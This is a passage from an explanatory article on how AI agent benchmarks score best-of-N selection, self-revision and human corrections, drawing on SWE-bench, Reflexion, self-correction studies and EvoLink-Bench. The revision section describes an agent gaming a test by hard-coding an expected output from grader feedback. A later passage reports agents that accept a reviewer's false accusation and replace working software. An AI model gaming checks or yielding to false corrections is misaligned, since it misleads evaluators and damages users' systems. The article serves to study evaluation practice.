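If tasks differ in difficulty, the wrong answers accumulate on the hard ones. Agent A always passes half of its tasks and never passes the other half. With the same verifier and one attempt per task, it delivers a right answer on 47.5% of tasks and a wrong one on 5%. With up to five attempts, right answers rise only to 50%, while wrong answers rise to 20.5%. This is because the verifier now has up to five chances to accept a wrong answer on each impossible task, and it accepts one with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. For agent B, which has an even chance on every task, the extra attempts raise right answers from 47.5% to 88% and wrong ones only from 5% to 9%.

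A verifier's mistakes can also be concentrated on certain tasks. Suppose the verifier has a blind spot on one task in ten, where it accepts any wrong answer, and never accepts a wrong answer elsewhere. Its average false acceptance rate is still 10%. With p = 0.3 on every task, five attempts then produce a right answer on 76% of tasks and a wrong one on 7%, which is better than the table's figures, and the 7% doesn't grow with more attempts. This result depends on the blind spots falling on tasks at random. If they coincide with the tasks that the agent can't do, as they may when the agent and verifier are the same model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer on the first attempt at each of those tasks.

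An average f from a validation set is therefore not enough to predict how often the selected attempt will succeed. The operator has to run the whole procedure, with the agent and verifier together, and check the submissions with an independent grader.

### When the agent's own model writes the checks

Asgari and colleagues did this for a system called SelfSuite, which they tested on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Before the tests, GPT-5.5 read the public policy and tool descriptions for each domain and wrote a set of judges, usually one to three, which the researchers then froze. One judge might check the final state, another whether the agent had followed policy, and a third whether it had changed anything it shouldn't have.

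GPT-5.5 served as both agent and judge. After each attempt, the software read back the affected records so that the judges could check the outcome as well as the agent's account of it. If the judges failed the first attempt, the agent got one more. A cautious rule then chose between the two. An attempt that passed beat one that failed, and ties went to the first attempt. Otherwise, the second replaced the first only if its score was higher by a set margin. The margin was 0.15 in the single runs and 0.30 in the repeated experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges had no access to the benchmark's answers.

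The second attempt began with feedback on the first, so the gains reflect both selection and revision. The experiment still shows all three scores side by side. In the table, the figures for "fresh" judges come from single runs with no labelled examples. The "calibrated" figures are averages over five runs, after the researchers had used ten labelled tasks per domain to check the judges and, where it helped, adjust them. The first-attempt figures for the calibrated runs are the selected scores minus the reported gains.

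| Domain | First attempt, fresh | Selected, fresh | First attempt, calibrated | Selected, calibrated | Perfect choice between attempts, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62.0% | 66.0% | 62.5% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| Retail | 81.6% | 83.3% | 83.2% | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| Telecom | 70.2% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| AppWorld (normal) | 90.5% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 90.8% | 91.1% |

With fresh judges, selection helped in the three customer-service domains but lowered the AppWorld score by a net one task out of 168. A difference of one task in one run could easily be chance, but it shows that selection can lower a score even under a rule designed to protect the first attempt.

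The last column shows what an oracle would have scored by always choosing the better of the agent's attempts. The calibrated judges fell short of it by 2.0 points on airline, 4.3 on retail, 4.6 on telecom and 0.3 on AppWorld. They achieved half of the possible gain from the second attempt on telecom (4.6 points out of 9.2), but only about a fifth of it on retail (1.0 out of 5.3).

The difference fits the formula, since the telecom judges accepted 13% of wrong attempts and the retail judges accepted 53%, while both rejected about a quarter of right ones. When a judge accepts a wrong attempt, the agent gets no second try at that task. A judge that accepts half of all wrong attempts may also choose a wrong second attempt over a right first one.

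The fresh judges, by contrast, were far too strict. In the airline domain they passed only 6% of tasks, although the agent got 66% right, so nearly every task received a second attempt. This did little harm to the score, because the selection rule kept the first attempt unless the second was clearly better, but it used more computation. Asgari and colleagues did not adjust their comparisons for the additional calls, so part of the advantage over an agent that tries once may come from the extra computation.

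Some judges contribute little, as results from a second model show. When Claude Opus 4.8 was both agent and judge on the telecom tasks, it often produced a right answer but failed to identify it, and an oracle would have scored 18.4 points higher than the system did. On average, the judge gave wrong attempts slightly higher scores than right ones.

### Wrong patches that pass the official tests

Those experiments treated the verdicts of the benchmark's grader as correct, but such verdicts are sometimes wrong too. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) re-examined patches that coding agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified and to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 problems. They found 345 wrong patches that had passed the official tests, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified.

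One of the problems came from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in either of its two inputs, x and y. The official test used data with x and y missing from the same rows. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removed the missing values from x and from y separately. The patch passes the test because the two lists stay the same length when both values are missing together. If only x has a gap, the lists differ in length and the function stops with an error.

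To find such cases, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests for each problem. They ran these tests on each agent's patch and on the human developers' reference patch, and flagged any agent patch that behaved differently. Two of the researchers reviewed the flagged cases by hand and found 36 problems with inadequate tests. The team also found defects in the program that reads the test logs, which had by themselves let wrong patches through. The corrections changed the positions of 40.9% of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24.4% of those on Verified, where the top two systems became tied.

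These errors affect both first-attempt scores and repaired outcomes, but repeated attempts magnify them. Suppose an agent can't solve a certain problem, but 2% of its patches pass the tests anyway. A single attempt will almost always count as a failure, while under pass@50 the problem will count as solved 64% of the time. A selector that runs the official tests would then choose an incorrect patch because it passes them. Oracle selection is only as reliable as the grader it uses, and when a pass@k curve is still rising at high k, some of the increase may come from incorrect patches that the tests don't catch.

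### Publishing the best run

Selection can also take place after the benchmark is finished. A developer runs the whole benchmark ten times and publishes the highest score.

If scores are normally distributed across runs, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, so publishing the best of ten runs would raise the reported score by about 2.3 points. The gain would be about 1.7 points with five runs and about 0.8 with two.

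With the same data, selecting the best attempt at each task raises a score far more than selecting the best whole run, because a run that is lucky on some tasks is usually unlucky on others. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, a perfect choice among five attempts at each task would have raised DeepSWE-preview's score from 34.4% to 52.9%. Users can get this per-task gain if they have a verifier that can make the same choices. They can never get the gain from selecting the best run, because their next run will on average return to the mean.

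A developer can do the same thing without intending to mislead. Someone who tries ten equally good versions of a prompt, runs each once and keeps the one that scores highest has also selected the best of ten runs. To avoid the error, the developer can choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another, or run the chosen version again and publish only the new result.

### What leaderboards allow and what they disclose

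SWE-bench accepts systems that select among several attempts, which is reasonable for comparing products because a customer who buys such a system also gets its selector.

Readers can't always tell which leaderboard entries choose the best of several attempts. When Martinez and Franch (2025) studied 68 entries on SWE-Bench Lite and 79 on SWE-Bench Verified for *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, submitters did not have to disclose how they had obtained their results, so the researchers had to reconstruct the designs from papers, blog posts, code and LinkedIn posts. They don't regard the lack of disclosure as a weakness, because it lets companies take part without revealing trade secrets. But a company could state how many attempts it made per problem, and what it used to choose among them, without revealing much about its design.

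SWE-rebench, a paper on a benchmark that keeps adding new software problems, is more critical. It says that teams who test their own systems can report pass@N as pass@1, or make implicit use of information from the final tests. It also warns that publishing only the best of several runs overstates what a model can do. The paper identifies these risks but names no offenders and doesn't estimate how common the practices are.

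Whether a score is pass@1 or pass@N depends on how the submitted attempt was chosen. If a system writes ten patches, uses its own tests to pick one, and the official grader checks only that patch, the score is pass@1. If the official tests picked the patch, the score is pass@10, even if the leaderboard labels it pass@1. The submitted patch looks the same in both cases, so only a record of the run can distinguish them.

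SWE-rebench avoids this ambiguity by running every model itself, with the same simple harness and prompts. It runs the full benchmark five times and reports the average's standard error and pass@5. The team acknowledges that a model might score higher in a harness tuned to it. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" comparison involves a similar tradeoff, but SWE-bench warns that results from the first and second versions of its harness are not necessarily comparable. The first version set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, and the second leaves it unset.

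### Proofs that a computer can check

The case for selection is strongest in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean checks each step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Its false acceptance rate for the formal statement is practically zero. With f = 0, the formula gives a probability of 1 that an accepted answer is right, at any success rate above zero and after any number of attempts. Failed attempts do no harm beyond the cost of computing, so the user has no reason to care which attempt succeeded.

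Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but this can be much easier than checking the proof. One recent theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function has a 199-page proof. The theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for error (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

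That theorem is part of a release OpenAI made on 6 October 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model. According to Leech and colleagues, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

The rest depended on less reliable checks, which missed some errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. A proof checker rejects an argument that depends on a wrong sign. Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

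Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but hard problems need such strict checking because when most attempts fail, even a low rate of false acceptance can make a large share of the accepted proofs wrong. If a model proves 9% of the problems it attempts, and reviewers accept 95% of its right proofs and 5% of its wrong ones, then by the formula about a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If the model were usually right, few of the proofs the same reviewers accepted would be wrong.

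### Why the number of problems attempted still matters

A perfect verifier guarantees that the results a developer publishes are correct, but it gives no information about the attempts the developer leaves out. For the October release, TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems attempted. The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%.

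Dent (2026) adds in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The selection was mainly among problems rather than among many attempts at the same problem, so the 9% is closer to a first-attempt score than to pass@k. Some results took more effort, such as the zeta function theorem, which OpenAI excludes from its standard procedure.

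Mathematicians who want to use the theorems care only about the 372 results, not the other 3,600 or so problems. Solving hundreds of open problems is an extraordinary achievement at any success rate. But a mathematician who wants to know whether the model would solve her own problem needs to know the success rate and how the roughly 4,000 problems compare with hers. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate. The two rates measure the same ability only if the two sets of problems were equally hard and the model worked on them in the same way.

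The number of attempts also changes the cost. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each published result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. There were almost ten unsuccessful attempts for every result, so if each cost as much as a successful one, the full cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000. That may still be cheap for an open problem, but someone planning a similar project would need to know the full cost.

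An earlier release shows that readers can't judge how often a system succeeds without knowing how many problems it attempted. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what it called "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without solving them. The ten successes could have come from twelve attempts or several thousand, and readers couldn't determine which even if a computer had checked every proof.

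## Agents that revise their own failed work

An agent can revise a failed submission, whereas an operator who selects among attempts leaves each one unchanged. The agent keeps whatever was right in the first version, but it also starts from the mistaken idea. How much revision helps depends largely on what the agent learns about the failure and the source of that information.

### The steps of a revision loop

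Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A revision loop has five steps:

1. Submission: the agent hands in a function that sorts the list and returns the middle element.
2. Feedback: a test runs the function on the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The function returns 3, but the median is 2.5.
3. Diagnosis: the agent works out that it forgot lists of even length, which have no single middle element.
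4. New submission: it rewrites the function to average the two middle elements and hands it in again.
5. Stopping rule: the loop ends when the tests pass, when the agent declares the work finished, or when it has used up its allowed submissions.

The stopping rule has a large effect on the score. An agent that decides for itself when to stop may go on to change a function that was already correct. This can't happen if the grader decides, because the loop ends at the first correct answer.

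### Where the feedback comes from

An agent can write its own feedback by rereading and criticising the function it wrote, but this adds no new facts about the task.

Other feedback comes from sources that a real user would also have, such as a compiler's error message, a test that ships with the project, or a payment tool's error for a nonexistent order number. Although this feedback adds facts, the agent would also learn them in real use, so a score that relies on them still reflects how the product would perform.

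Feedback from the grader draws on the answer key, which exists only in the test. Even a bare "wrong" reveals something about the key. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about the subject is given a question with five options. Its first guess is right 20% of the time. If the grader tells it when it is wrong and it never repeats a guess, it finds the right answer within three submissions 60% of the time, and within five every time.

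More detailed grader feedback reveals more about the tests. An agent that learns the expected result for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 could add a line that returns 2.5 for only that list. The function would then pass the test but fail on almost every other list of even length. Evaluators can catch this by showing the agent some tests and scoring it on others.

### Early gains that needed the answer key

Two methods from 2023 made revision popular. In *Self-Refine*, a single model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it until it meets a stopping condition, without further training. In *Reflexion*, the agent writes a short note on what went wrong and reads it before the next try. The Reflexion agent solved 91.0% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

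For these coding problems, the agent wrote up to six tests to check its own programs. Of the programs that passed these tests, only 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the gains reported on reasoning questions to earlier experiments' use of the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without those answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

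| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once correct | Revised twice, without the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Every earlier gain in accuracy became a loss. The models could not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, and on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

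A short formula shows how the stopping rule produces this. Let s be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. After revision, the score is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)r

Suppose an agent gets 80% of its first answers right, and revision fixes 20% of the wrong answers but breaks 5% of the right ones. The score after revision is still 80% (76% + 4%). If the grader stops the loop at every right answer, the agent can't break any, and the score rises to 84% although the agent revises no better than before. The better the first answers are, the harder it is to gain from revision without the grader's help. At a first-answer score of 95%, an agent has to fix 19% of its wrong answers for every 1% of right answers it breaks to keep its score from falling.

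Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt can make revision look useful. Self-Refine had reported that revision raised scores on a constrained writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its revision prompt described the requirements more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

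*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that models can correct themselves if the temperature is zero and the prompt doesn't hint that the answer is wrong. Its evidence covers four models and six datasets, without error bars. Huang and colleagues had also tried a neutral prompt at temperature zero. Revision lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to 36.5%, but GPT-4-Turbo's only from 91.5% to 90.0%, or three questions out of 200. There is therefore strong evidence that unaided revision harmed the weaker models of that period, but only weak evidence that it harmed the better ones.

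### Revision and fresh starts on the same budget

An agent that revises four times has written five programs, so comparing it with an agent that wrote one is unfair. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared all the programs a revising agent wrote with the same number written from scratch. Both methods could use the full set of tests to recognise a success.

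The results depended on how the agent divided its budget. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each puzzle and revised each failure once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two and revised each failure ten times, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Writing more first drafts helped more than revising each one repeatedly. Poor diagnosis of errors also limited the gains. When a stronger model explained the errors, the weaker model's revisions beat both its own unaided revisions and writing fresh programs at every budget.

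*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared elaborate agents with three very simple ones on HumanEval. All the agents could run the example tests that come with each problem, which a user would also have. The grader then applied its own tests.

- Retry asks the same model again, up to five times in all, until a program passes the example tests. The temperature stays at zero, but the output still varies a little.
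- Warming does the same but raises the temperature in steps from 0 to 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

None of the three shows the model its failed program. The table gives averages over five runs from the 2024 version of *AI Agents That Matter*, with the cost of running all 164 problems. The LDB agent debugs its program, and the LATS agent searches through alternative solutions.

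| Agent | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best of the elaborate agents at less than half the cost. Reflexion, run here on a newer version of GPT-4 than in 2023, cost twice as much as a single try and scored slightly lower. Escalation cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4 alone but lost accuracy, because programs from the cheap models sometimes passed the example tests and then failed the grader's tests.

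The comparison supports testing revising agents against plain retries at the same budget. Kapoor and colleagues call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy, so a gain that plain retries can match is not evidence for a new design. They also acknowledge that revision may help more on problems harder than HumanEval's. They point to OpenAI's o1, which learned in training to plan and reflect and outperformed GPT-4o with retries and reflection at equal computing cost. Such models do some of their revision before the first submission, so even a first-attempt score reflects it.

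### What newer models changed

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025, allowing each up to four revisions. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The error messages used for revision came from the same tests that decided the score. Some of the gain also had little to do with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval partly because the harness sometimes failed to extract the code from its long replies, which lowered its first-attempt scores.

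Arimbur also compared revision with five fresh samples for four of the models. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with fresh samples (79.9% against 76.8%). Llama 3.3 70B did better with revision (93.3% against 90.9%), as did Llama 4 Scout, and Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% either way. Revision also used fewer tokens, but the token comparison is biased in its favor because the revising agent stopped as soon as it succeeded, while the other method always used five samples, even when the first solved the problem.

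In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) used the idea of a placebo from medicine to compare ways of retrying failed code. After a failure, a small coding model got up to eight more tries under one of four conditions: the original prompt alone, its failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, the program with real test output, or the program with test output and an instruction to reflect first. When every condition could stop at its first success, fresh samples from the original prompt used the least compute.

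The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the problems without retries and 68.8% when it retried with test feedback, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. When it retried from the original prompt alone, it solved 74.9%. The bare notice worked exactly as well as the real test output, so the content of the feedback added nothing measurable. Showing the models their failed program hurt their results because they tended to copy it. Between 33% and 68% of the retries that included the old program produced a nearly identical one, compared with 2% to 14% of the fresh retries. By seven billion parameters, the conditions no longer differed significantly.

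Small models may be bad at reading test output, so the result might not extend to frontier models. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took a fixed set of 194 failed functions and 126 failed software patches and had each model revise the same failure under every combination of three aids (time to plan, information about the task, and results from public tests). They scored the revisions on separate hidden tests. The model revised once in every condition, including the one without any aid, so comparing the conditions cancelled out the benefit of simply trying again.

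Lyu and colleagues found that a description of what the program had to do raised the share of hidden tests passed by 5 to 14 points, depending on the model and the type of task, while test feedback raised it by at most 3. Yet when the models could choose one aid, three of the four frontier models asked for test feedback in 95% to 100% of cases, and gained less than they would have by choosing at random. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning, so the results may understate how much a model in normal use learns from a failed test.

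In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared independent samples with tool-using agents on 216 competition problems from the website Codeforces. The independent samples did better both at equal cost and at an equal number of model calls. Overall, newer models do gain from revising, but most of the evidence indicates that little of that gain comes from test feedback. All of the evidence concerns code, where starting over is easy. A long task on which an agent has already done several hours of correct work is a better candidate for revision, but these experiments don't cover such tasks.

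### How much revision recovered in EvoLink-Bench

*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) used longer and more varied tasks. Agents worked through sequences of office, data, coding and customer-service tasks, in which files could carry over from one task to the next. An agent could submit up to three times per task. After a rejection, it received the evaluator's feedback on that task and continued from where it had left off. Reference solutions stayed hidden, and in the office tasks the feedback covered only observable faults.

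The analysis of retries covers two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, each in five agent frameworks (harnesses with their own tools and memory). Each model attempted 325 tasks in every framework under three settings for how much the agent could keep between tasks, for a total of 4,875 runs per model.

| Outcome | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted on first submission | 2,910 (59.69%) | 3,341 (68.53%) |
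| Accepted on second | 238 (4.88%) | 215 (4.41%) |
| Accepted on third | 89 (1.83%) | 79 (1.62%) |
| Not accepted after three | 912 (18.71%) | 716 (14.69%) |
| Not accepted, fewer than three | 726 (14.89%) | 503 (10.32%) |
| Error or timeout | 0 | 21 (0.43%) |

Two extra submissions raised acceptance by 6.71 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and by 6.03 for GLM-5.3. Of the runs that submitted a second time, 24.75% and 27.63%, respectively, eventually passed. Those rates leave out runs that failed once and never tried again. Of all the runs that were not accepted at first, only 16.6% and 19.2% eventually passed.

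Two failures show why feedback often didn't help. One agent had to write a script that reproduced a security flaw. It tested the script with a temporary setting that pointed Python to the source code, and the script failed without that setting. The agent submitted three times without fixing this, because its own test kept passing. Another agent had to write a log file into a given folder, but it joined the folder and file names without a slash, so the folder "logs" produced a file called "logstask_func.log". Its test used a folder name that already ended in a slash, which hid the fault through all three submissions.

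Recovery also differed between frameworks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the OpenCode framework had the highest acceptance rate for first submissions, 64.10%, and gained 4.93 points from later ones. DeepSeek Harness started at 62.87% and gained 11.49 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues warn that retry gains alone cannot establish that DeepSeek Harness makes better use of feedback. The frameworks retry different sets of failed tasks, and they may put different amounts of work into each submission. An agent that carelessly fails easy tasks has more room to improve on retries. The Prime Agent framework gained only 3.70 points, but in 28.92% of its runs it stopped without success before using all three submissions.

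EvoLink-Bench had no group of agents that retried without feedback, so it can't show that the feedback itself produced the six or seven points. A fresh attempt can also succeed where the first one failed. In Wang and colleagues' tests of game repairs, GPT-6 Astra failed 18 tasks at first and solved seven of them within two fresh attempts. The EvoLink-Bench runs also used several versions of the software and didn't have equal budgets, and Chen, Lu and colleagues present the results as descriptive.

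### Choosing at random which failure to show

If an agent fails a task once and then passes it after feedback, the pass is weak evidence that the feedback worked. The agent may pass that task half the time anyway, or it may have made a change that would have helped no matter which failure it was shown.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) separates these explanations for systems that rewrite an agent's code or instructions instead of revising a single piece of work. The editor, which may be the same agent, sees one of the agent's failures, chosen at random. After the edit, the new version repeats the tasks. The failures that the editor didn't see serve as a control group. They have the same chance of a lucky second run and benefit equally from any general improvement, so only the feedback can make the failure the editor saw more likely to be fixed than the rest.

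The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, chooses failures this way, and its logs are public. In 145 edits, the agents fixed the failure the system had been shown 8.3% of the time and their other failures 11.6% of the time. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so the logs give no evidence that the feedback steered the edits. The edits may still have been useful, because an edit that removes a cause common to all the failures would make them all equally likely to be fixed. The feedback also reaches the editing agent only indirectly, since one model reads the failure and writes a deliberately general proposal, and the agent that carries it out never sees the failure.

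In later experiments, He showed a small model, Qwen3-4B, a question it had failed along with the correct answer, and had it rewrite its own instructions. Here the feedback did steer the edits. The model then answered the question it had been shown correctly in 51.9% of cases, compared with 27.4% for other questions it had failed. In a second study, He kept the question fixed and varied the feedback. Showing the model its failure on that question, rather than on a similar one, raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the increase was 6.7 points and not statistically significant.

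Fixing the chosen question didn't make Qwen3-4B better overall. Before the first of these experiments, it answered 143 of 180 questions correctly and failed 37. An average edit fixed about 10 of the failures but broke about 44 of the correct answers, so the score fell by 19 points. An evaluator who had rerun only the failures would have reported a repair rate of 28% and missed the damage. More than half of the broken answers failed because of their format, often because the model had rewritten the line that told it how to present its answer. In the second study, He prevented the model from editing that line, and the losses nearly disappeared.

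Revising a single piece of work can do the same kind of damage, as Huang and colleagues' results without the correct answers show. A loop that ends when the grader accepts the work cannot reveal this damage, because accepted work is never revised. To measure it, an evaluator can have the agent revise every submission, without telling it which are right, and count how many change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

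### The case for scoring revised work

The usual defence of revised scores is that people also revise their work. Arimbur objects that a single-try score departs sharply from how programmers write code, since a developer normally writes a draft, runs it, reads the error and tries again. Users expect coding agents to do the same, so a benchmark that banned revision would measure a product that nobody uses.

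This is a good argument against banning revision, but it doesn't justify giving agents the grader's feedback while they revise. If unprompted fixes before submission count as part of the first attempt, an agent may already run the visible tests and correct its program as often as it likes. Kapoor and colleagues' baselines did this, and the grader evaluated only the final program. A first-attempt score can therefore cover most of what a developer does between draft and delivery.

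The case for scoring repaired outcomes is stronger when agents revise after submission, in jobs where reviewers send work back. A maintainer who rejects a patch usually says why, and an agent that responds well to the rejection is more useful than one that doesn't. A first-submission score would rank OpenCode above DeepSeek Harness in EvoLink-Bench, but after three submissions DeepSeek Harness leads 74.36% to 69.03%. A team that reviews every patch could reasonably prefer DeepSeek Harness. For the score to apply to that team, the feedback in the test has to resemble what its reviewers would write, and the team has to account for the time they spend reviewing.

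The number of revisions an evaluation allows, like k in pass@k, should match what users will tolerate. In Arimbur's tests, the first two revisions produced 76% to 95% of the total gain, so an evaluator who stops there misses little of the gain and stays closer to normal use. Reporting the acceptance rate after each submission, as EvoLink-Bench does, lets readers use the rate for the number of submissions they would tolerate.

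## Corrections by people and damage that a correction leaves behind

When a maintainer sends a patch back or a supervisor moves a misdirected refund, the repair takes that person's time. The repaired outcome doesn't show how much time this took, or whether the agent's first version did damage before the correction.

### Ninety builds of one application

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) reports on 90 runs in which agents used the same detailed specification to build an online board where a team posts, moves and discusses cards. The runs differed in the model, the harness, the amount of reasoning, the instructions about visual design, and whether the agent had a tool for testing the application in a browser.

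A human evaluator checked each application against 14 criteria, such as whether users could move cards between columns and whether data survived a restart. For each criterion, the application earned 3 points if it passed when the agent first handed it over, 2 if it passed after one corrective prompt, and 1 if it still failed after repeated prompts. The prompts described only the symptom, so the agent had to diagnose the problem itself.

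If all 14 criteria fail at first and the agent fixes each after one prompt, the run earns 14 × 2 = 28 of the 42 points, two-thirds of the maximum, even though nothing worked on delivery. An agent that fails every criterion and never fixes any still gets 14 points. Good runs bunch at the top of the scale, where a flawless delivery can score only one point more than one that a person had to send back.

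The totals therefore hid a large difference between two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 40.7 points and its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged 41.3. One criterion was whether the application ran in Docker, a system that packages software with everything it needs. At the "High" reasoning setting, it did so at the first try in 5 of 26 runs with Opus 4.6 and 18 of 24 with Opus 4.7. (The averages cover all of each model's runs, including some at a higher setting.)

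With the newer model, first-try failures to start the application on a developer's own computer rose from 1 in 26 runs to 10 in 24. The agents eventually fixed all of these faults and all the Docker faults, so each fault lowered the score by one point. The Docker improvement raised the score by about 0.56 points per run, and the increase in startup failures lowered it by 0.38.

Mehta also compared the High setting with "xHigh", which makes the model reason for longer. The table covers Opus 4.7, with six runs for each combination. A run counted as perfect if it needed no corrective prompt.

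| Set-up | Perfect at first try, High | Perfect at first try, xHigh | Median cost, High | Median cost, xHigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $3.06 | $3.33 |
| With browser-testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $4.34 | $5.59 |
| With full design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | $4.28 | $5.17 |
| With one-paragraph design prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | $4.14 | $4.73 |

Over the first three rows, more reasoning raised the number of perfect runs from 5 to 16 of 18 and cut corrective prompts from 16 to 3, but the average total rose only from 41.0 to 41.8. The testing tool raised costs without making the agents clearly more reliable, because most failures were in building and starting the application, before there was an interface to test.

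The last row weakens the case for a general effect of reasoning. With a short instruction to make the interface look polished, extra reasoning did not increase the number of perfect runs. However, Mehta made those runs several weeks after the others, and each cell has only six runs.

The study was also limited to one task and one human grader, and Mehta did not assign the conditions at random. The evaluator tested every application on Windows, but some agents had worked in a Unix-like environment, and that difference may have caused some failures. The results show that totals can hide how much correction a model needs, but not how often this happens with other software.

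### The price of a correction

Repair burden is the number of corrections needed to reach the repaired outcome. Mehta estimates it by counting the criteria that earned 2 points. For the first three rows of the table, the estimate fell from 0.89 corrections per run to 0.17.

This count is a lower bound because it omits prompts about faults that the agent never fixed. The omission favors the weakest agents most. Two runs with locally hosted Qwen models averaged 4.5 counted corrections, but that average excludes the repeated prompts about seven criteria that remained unresolved.

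To put a price on repair, an evaluator can convert it into human time:

minutes per delivered task = (R + b × C) / d

R is the time a person needs to review the first submission, b is the average number of corrections, C is the time each correction takes, including another check, and d is the share of tasks that end in an acceptable result.

Suppose a review takes 10 minutes, a correction takes 15, and the agent eventually delivers every task. With Mehta's counts, the High setting requires about 23 minutes of human time per task (10 + 0.89 × 15), and xHigh requires 12.5. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, xHigh saves almost $11 per task for an extra $0.27 to $1.25 in computing. If each correction took only one minute, xHigh would save about 72 cents, less than the extra computing cost with the testing tool.

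The share of delivered tasks matters too. If the reviewer had to give up on one task in five, 23 minutes per task would become 29 minutes per delivered task, and somebody would still have to do the abandoned work. Even with a perfect first-attempt score, the reviewer would still spend 10 minutes on each task unless there was enough evidence to justify skipping some reviews.

The formula assumes that the person giving the correction is right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what happens when that person is wrong, by falsely accusing agents of mistakes in correct work. In one scenario, a supposed contract with a partner requires software builds to keep using a runtime that is no longer supported. An agent that accepts the claim replaces a working system with an outdated one. Real reviewers are sometimes wrong, so a test in which every correction is justified may underestimate both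 the repair burden and the damage.

### What it takes to undo an action

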